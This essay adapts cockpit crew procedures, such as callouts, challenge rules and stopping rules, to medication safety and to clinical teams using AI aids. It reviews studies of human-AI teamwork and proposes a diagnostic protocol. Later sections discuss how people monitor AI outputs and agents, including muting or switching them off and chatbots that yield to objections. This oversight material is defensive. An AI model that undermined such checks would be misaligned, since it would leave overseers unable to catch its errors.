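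The dose still seemed large to her. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that she thought of asking the head nurse, saw that the head nurse was busy, and scanned the barcode on the first tablet instead. The scan confirmed the dose. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme. His mother had told him to expect a lot of pills before his procedure, so he did not object. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

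Wachter told GBH that people defer to technology "because we’ve gotten so used to it being righter than we are". In this case, the clinicians also deferred to one another. The pharmacist could take the doctor's signature as evidence that the dose was right, and the nurse could assume that both a doctor and a pharmacist had approved it. The Hospitalist's *Potential Dangers of Using Technology in Healthcare* (2016) says that every physician, pharmacist and nurse involved carried out the order exactly as the record stated it.

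The nurse's only cross-check was the barcode scan, which compared the tablets with the order. The scan would have caught the wrong drug or the wrong patient, but not an error in the order itself, just as the cockpit map cannot show that a waypoint was mistyped.

### Which procedure could have stopped it

The error would have been easiest to catch when the doctor re-entered the dose. The pharmacy had asked for 160 milligrams, so it could have checked the new order against a figure that did not depend on the ordering screen. If the pharmacist had phoned the doctor and read out the calculated total, "6,160 milligrams, thirty-eight and a half tablets", one of them would very probably have questioned it.

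The useful number to read out is the one the automation is going to act on, as with the altitude on a pilot's main display. The doctor believed she had ordered 160 milligrams, so if she had called out the dose she intended, it would have sounded right to both of them.

An agreed limit would have helped the nurse more than a general instruction to speak up, because she already had a doubt but could not tell whether it was worth interrupting a busy colleague. If the ward had required staff to call the pharmacy before giving more than ten tablets of one drug at a time, she could have followed the rule without knowing anything about Septra or seeming to accuse anyone of a mistake. The two-challenge rule would not have helped, because she never made a first challenge.

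Many hospitals ask two nurses to check high-risk drugs independently, but that check would have offered little protection here. A second nurse who compared the tablets with the same order would also have found that they matched. To catch the error, the nurse would have had to look up the usual dose.

The computer could have enforced a limit by refusing any dose far above the usual maximum. Warnings that staff can click past are less reliable. In Ophthalmology Business, a doctor describes seeing such alerts five to ten times a day. *The downsides of automating health care* (Skeptical Scalpel, 2015) reports that the hospital's own analysis listed "alert fatigue" among the causes, along with an overly complex ordering program, a busy pharmacy, and a culture that may have discouraged people from questioning authority or the computer.

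Skeptical Scalpel, a surgeon who blogs under that name, thinks a pharmacist counting out the pills by hand twenty years earlier would probably have questioned the order. That seems likely, but the same pharmacist would also have had to read doctors' handwriting and could have misread it. In UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015), Wachter says patients are far safer with computers than without them.

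He would rather see better design. At Boeing, he met engineers who had worked on the cockpit of the 777 and would never have considered releasing it before pilots had spent thousands of hours testing it while the engineers watched. An ordering screen that asked for the unit every time, or showed the dose in tablets, might have made a callout unnecessary. Thorough testing does not remove every mode error, since the Asiana crew were flying a 777, but it is still better to fix a design flaw than to train thousands of people to work around it.

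### The cockpit procedures on a ward

Two pilots sit side by side for hours and can see the same displays, but hospital staff often handle an order one after another in different rooms, as they did at UCSF. Making one of them the "monitor" would achieve little if that person saw the order for ten seconds and then turned to another patient. The role fits better in an operating room or intensive care unit, where several people stay with one patient. On an ordinary ward, a manager could require a specific check at a particular handover, such as reading out the total dose when an order comes back after being corrected.

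Hospitals have more independent evidence to check against than cockpits do. A monitor may show a normal oxygen level, but anyone can look at whether the patient's lips are blue. Staff can also repeat a blood test or ask the patient a question. But many of these checks take longer than a glance at a standby instrument.

Callouts should work wherever a machine has settings that two people can see, such as an infusion pump, which delivers a drug into a vein at a set rate. One nurse sets the rate and says it aloud with its unit, and the other reads it from the pump's display. The display needs to show the unit as well as the number, or the nurses will repeat the UCSF mistake.

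Challenge rules have been the easiest aviation procedures to adapt to medicine because they concern people rather than machines. TeamSTEPPS, a teamwork programme from a US government health agency, has its own two-challenge rule, under which staff take an unacknowledged concern up the chain of command instead of taking control as a pilot would. But medicine often lacks the agreed limits that make a challenge easy. Pilots can use set criteria to judge whether an approach is stable at 500 feet, while two competent doctors can disagree about whether a patient's symptoms fit a diagnosis.

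Stopping is also less simple in medicine than in aviation. A crew that goes around usually returns to a safe height with time to think. A doctor who withholds a drug while the team argues has still made a treatment decision, and the patient may get worse in the meantime. A hospital that copies the go-around has to specify what the team does for the patient during the pause.

Failure training seems to suit hospitals, since many already run simulations and can make a monitor or an AI aid give a wrong answer. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* describes an experiment of this type, in a realistic simulated intensive care unit. The researchers estimated how well clinicians spot unsafe treatment recommendations from an AI tool, and used eye tracking to record where they looked. They could also study how staff talked to one another about the AI, which written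 case descriptions cannot show.

### The same procedures in a team using AI

A language model has no flight mode annunciator, and its answer looks much the same whether it used the whole patient record or missed the last page. A team can still call out some facts about it, such as which documents it received and what it recommends. For an AI agent, which carries out tasks by itself, the closest equivalent to a flight mode is its current permissions. One team member can call out "It can read the files but not change them," and a colleague can check that against the settings.

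Finding time to monitor the system is a bigger problem. Suppose an AI system drafts 200 replies to customers an hour and a proper check takes two minutes. Checking every reply would take nearly seven people doing nothing else. A team supervising a fast AI system therefore has to choose which outputs people check, and it usually makes sense to choose those that would do the most harm if they were wrong.

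Cross-checks can easily lose their independence here as well. If a doctor asks a chatbot to check its own diagnosis, or pastes its summary of the notes into a second chatbot, the check shares the first chatbot's mistakes. Going back to the original notes or the patient avoids this.

*The AI Colleague*, a proposal for training health professionals, would extend the two-challenge rule to AI, so that questioning an algorithm's output becomes as routine as questioning a senior colleague's plan. That is a good norm, but the challenge should go to the person who is about to act on the output rather than to the AI. A captain who answers "correcting" has usually understood the problem, whereas a chatbot may change its answer only because someone objected, so its agreement is poor evidence that the objection was right.

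Training with failures has a different problem, because practice with one kind of failure may not help with another. An airliner's autopilot changes slowly, so an instructor can list its failures and teach them for years. AI companies replace their models every few months, and a new version may make different errors from those in the course. A team would have to update its exercises whenever the model changed. It could at least save real errors as they occur and use them in the next session.

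### NASA's proposal to treat automation as a crew member

In a 2018 paper from NASA and San Jose State University, Shively and colleagues propose going beyond teaching people to check automation. They argue that automation has become capable enough to count as a teammate, and that both CRM training and software design should reflect this.

One of the two main parts of their proposal is two-way communication between the pilot and the automation. Today a pilot can give the automation a command and read the result. The pilot could also give it facts it has no other way of getting, and the automation would show its confidence and its reasons. When a passenger falls ill, for example, the pilot might know which nearby city has the better hospital, while the automation can calculate how much fuel each diversion would need.

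The other part is a working agreement, which specifies in advance who does what under which conditions. The automation might be allowed to follow a route by itself until it detects a possible hazard, at which point it needs a human's approval to continue. An agreement can also set a threshold for making suggestions, so that the computer does not propose a new route every time the wind shifts slightly. Similar agreed limits make it easier for a first officer to challenge a captain.

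The pilots and the automation would monitor each other. The automation would track whether the pilots were keeping up with their tasks, and perhaps their heart rate and gaze. It might take control if a pilot became incapacitated. The pilots would be able to see how the automation reached a suggestion and whether it was working as intended.

Shively and colleagues acknowledge that much of this did not yet exist when they wrote. Typical automation could not evaluate a pilot's proposed option, explain its own suggestions, or compare options. They suggest a "scratch pad" where a pilot could enter a plan and see the predicted fuel use, arrival time and risk. They also had no good way for a computer to get the attention of a pilot who wasn't listening, which a colleague can do with a touch on the shoulder. The paper is a proposal and reports no experiment.

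Working agreements seem useful whether or not anyone calls the software a teammate. They would have given the UCSF staff a rule for unusually large doses. I expect most of the proposal's benefit to come from these agreements, because they can be written down, rehearsed and audited.

The main objection is to the word "teammate", because software does not share responsibility for the outcome as a human colleague does. Shively and colleagues accept that the pilot remains in command and is ultimately responsible. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Health Care Teams* likewise says that final accountability stays with clinicians when AI shapes a team's decisions.

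Making someone responsible for catching AI errors can be unfair to them. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recounts a question from Michelle Mello, a legal scholar at Stanford: if an AI system has been right the last twenty times and the doctor has learned to trust it, is it fair that the doctor gets sued when it goes wrong? An employer who gives someone this job should give them the time and information to do it.

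Calling the automation a teammate might also make people check it less, as having a human partner did in the Berlin experiments. Participants in those experiments did not think of the automation as their partner, so the results are only a reason for concern.

The other half of the objection is that software may not report its own state reliably. An annunciator normally shows the autopilot's actual mode, whereas a language model's stated confidence is one more output that can be wrong. Better models may give better confidence estimates, which would weaken this objection, but a team would need to measure the accuracy of those estimates on its own cases before relying on them.

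### Experiments with teams and AI

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players, in nine teams, competed alongside 16 AI systems over 24 games. On one type of question, the human players first agreed on an answer by themselves. They then saw answers from two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

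| Share of answers that were correct | |
|---|---|
| The team's first answer, without AI | 42.8% |
| One of the two AI answers, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better AI answer, if the team could always identify it | 77.6% |
| The team's final answer | 81.7% |

The teams did better than either the people or the AI systems would have done alone. They switched from a correct first answer to a wrong AI answer only 1.7 per cent of the time. That rate rose above 10 per cent when both AI systems gave the same wrong answer. A second AI would be least useful as a check in that situation.

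Agreement from an AI system could also keep teams from correcting a mistake. When a team's first answer was wrong, and one AI system agreed with it while the other had the right answer, the team failed to switch 64.5 per cent of the time. Writing down a first answer protects people from simply copying the AI, but it also gives them something to defend, and an AI that agrees with them makes that answer harder to abandon.

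The confidence scores helped little. When teams chose an answer because of its score, they were right 52.3 per cent of the time. One AI system answered "Willy Wonka" with 90 per cent confidence when the correct answer was Christ, and its team asked to silence it for the rest of the game. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were more useful, and teams that saw one were more likely to abandon a wrong answer. However, the researchers did not assign explanations at random, so the better explanations may have come with easier questions.

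Muting, the players' term for silencing an AI system, was the tournament's version of authority to stop. On another type of question, an AI teammate could answer without asking anyone, and a wrong answer could lose the team points. Eight of the nine teams scored more by muting than they would have by leaving their AI teammates on, but only 9 per cent of the muting decisions came at the best moment. The paper's figures on whether teams usually muted too early or too late are inconsistent. Teams might have done better by agreeing a limit beforehand, such as muting after two wrong answers, but Gor and colleagues did not test this.

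The research did not test a monitoring role or a script for challenging the AI. Every team gave its own answer first, so we can't tell how much that step helped. The questions were written to exploit the weaknesses of both people and AI, and the systems ran on models that have since been replaced, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The error rates should therefore not be applied to a hospital using a current model.

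A larger experiment tested AI that helps a group discuss a decision instead of giving it an answer. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) put 414 people into 138 groups of three and asked each group to choose the best of three job candidates in an online chat. Everyone saw four facts about each candidate, and each person also had two that the others could not see. Each person's information pointed to a different candidate, so a group had to pool its private facts to find the best one.

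Some groups worked alone. Others had a language model that summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too soon. The model was not told which candidate was best. It wrote to the whole group in one version and to each member privately in the other.

| | Groups in which all three chose the best candidate | Private facts shared about that candidate |
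|---|---|---|
| No AI | 15 of 46 (32.6%) | 1.7 |
| AI writing to each member | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 1.9 |
| AI writing to the group | 26 of 46 (56.5%) | 2.3 |

This is a large improvement from a fairly simple intervention, and it addresses the failure to combine information that led to the crash of United 173. But the groups with AI were also much more likely to vote unanimously, whether for the right candidate or a wrong one, which can hurt as well as help a team that is supposed to catch errors. Because a group only counted as correct if all three members agreed, some of the gain may have come from more agreement rather than better judgement.

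More fundamentally, the experiment did not test whether groups can detect a wrong AI recommendation, because the AI gave no advice on which candidate to choose. No one in the groups had an assigned role either. The experiment shows that prompts to share information and consider alternatives can help a group, but the same AI delivered all the prompts together, so the effect of the devil's advocate alone is unknown.

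### A protocol for a diagnosis with AI

A clinical team could combine these ideas with the cockpit procedures. Suppose a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with severe chest pain. An AI diagnostic aid suggests a heart attack and recommends a strong blood thinner. The doctor and nurse treating him have about two minutes to decide whether to trust it. They need to consider that he might have a tear in the aorta, the main artery from the heart. This can cause similar pain, and a blood thinner could make the tear much worse.

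| Step | What the team does | Evidence | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reading | Before seeing the AI's answer, the doctor and nurse each write down the likeliest cause and one dangerous alternative | Borrowed: the quiz teams answered first, but no group skipped this step | 60 seconds |
| Spoken AI output | The nurse reads out the AI's diagnosis and treatment, and the doctor points to them on the screen | Borrowed from cockpit callouts | 20 seconds |
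| Named contrary evidence | Each names a finding that the diagnosis does not explain, and reads its value from the chart or the patient | Untested in this form | 60 seconds |
| Challenge | Whoever sees a conflict states it and asks for a specific action, repeats it once if necessary, then calls a senior doctor | Borrowed: training in speaking up has had mixed results, and none of the trials involved AI | 30 seconds, when needed |
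| Stopping rule | Nobody gives the hazardous treatment until the team explains the finding or a senior doctor decides | Borrowed from the go-around, untested with AI | 30 seconds, when needed |

None of the steps deserves the label "tested", because no experiment described here has tried them in a clinical team with an AI aid.

The first reading comes before the AI's answer because people who see that answer early may never form their own. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The experiment did not test whether a first reading would have prevented this drop. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) argues for a related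 method, in which people and AI judge a case independently and someone combines the results.

The doctor and nurse should write their answers separately. If the doctor speaks first, the nurse may adopt the same diagnosis, and the team will lose its second opinion.

In this case, the nurse measures the blood pressure in both arms and finds a difference of 30 points. Nobody had entered that finding into the AI system, so it is independent of the AI's answer. An ordinary heart attack does not readily explain the difference, though it does not prove that the aorta is torn. The nurse might say, "The pressure is 30 higher in the right arm. Let's scan his aorta before we give the blood thinner."

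Teams should look for contrary evidence even when the AI agrees with their first reading. The quiz teams held to their mistakes most stubbornly when an AI system confirmed them. Many teams would be tempted to skip this step when the AI agrees, because agreement feels like a successful cross-check.

The stopping rule needs an exception for emergencies. If the patient is likely to die before the scan, the senior doctor may have to act on the best guess available. The rule should specify who that doctor is and what care continues in the meantime. Otherwise, a disagreement could leave the patient without any treatment.

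### What the protocol would cost

The three steps the team always carries out take 140 seconds. If one case in ten also needs a challenge and a stop, the average rises by 6 seconds to 146. With two people involved, each case takes a little under five minutes of staff time. These times are guesses, and they leave out the scan, which could take much longer than all five steps.

Using the protocol for 30 patients in a shift would occupy two people in an emergency department for 73 minutes. Few departments could spare them for that long. If the team used it only when the AI recommended something hazardous or hard to reverse, and that happened with five of the 30 patients, the total would fall to about 12 minutes. A doctor would also do part of the first reading even without the protocol.

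Whether the protocol is worthwhile depends on how often the AI is dangerously wrong and how often the team notices. Suppose the AI's advice would lead to serious harm in one of every 100 hazardous cases, and the protocol catches a third of those. The hospital would prevent one serious harm for every 300 uses, which would take about 24 hours of staff time, a small amount for the benefit. But if the protocol also delayed the right treatment in 2 per cent of cases, it would cause six needless delays for each harm prevented, and for heart attack patients those delays could matter more than the staff time.

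A hospital could measure both rates in simulation before using the protocol with patients. *The next frontier in healthcare simulation is human-AI teaming* calls for similar simulations and describes a hypothetical surgical team that disagrees about an AI system's suggestion. Researchers could give every team the same AI but only some teams the protocol, mix correct and incorrect advice, and record how often each group gave a harmful treatment or delayed a useful one. They should include cases in which the AI confirms a mistake the team has already made.

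Teams that supervise AI agents could adapt the same steps. For instance, before an agent changes a company's customer database, one person could write down how many records should change, and another could read out the number the agent proposes. If the first person expected about 40 and the agent proposes 4,000, they have a clear reason to stop it. The first person needs to get the expected number from a source other than the agent, and at least one of the two needs permission to switch the agent off.
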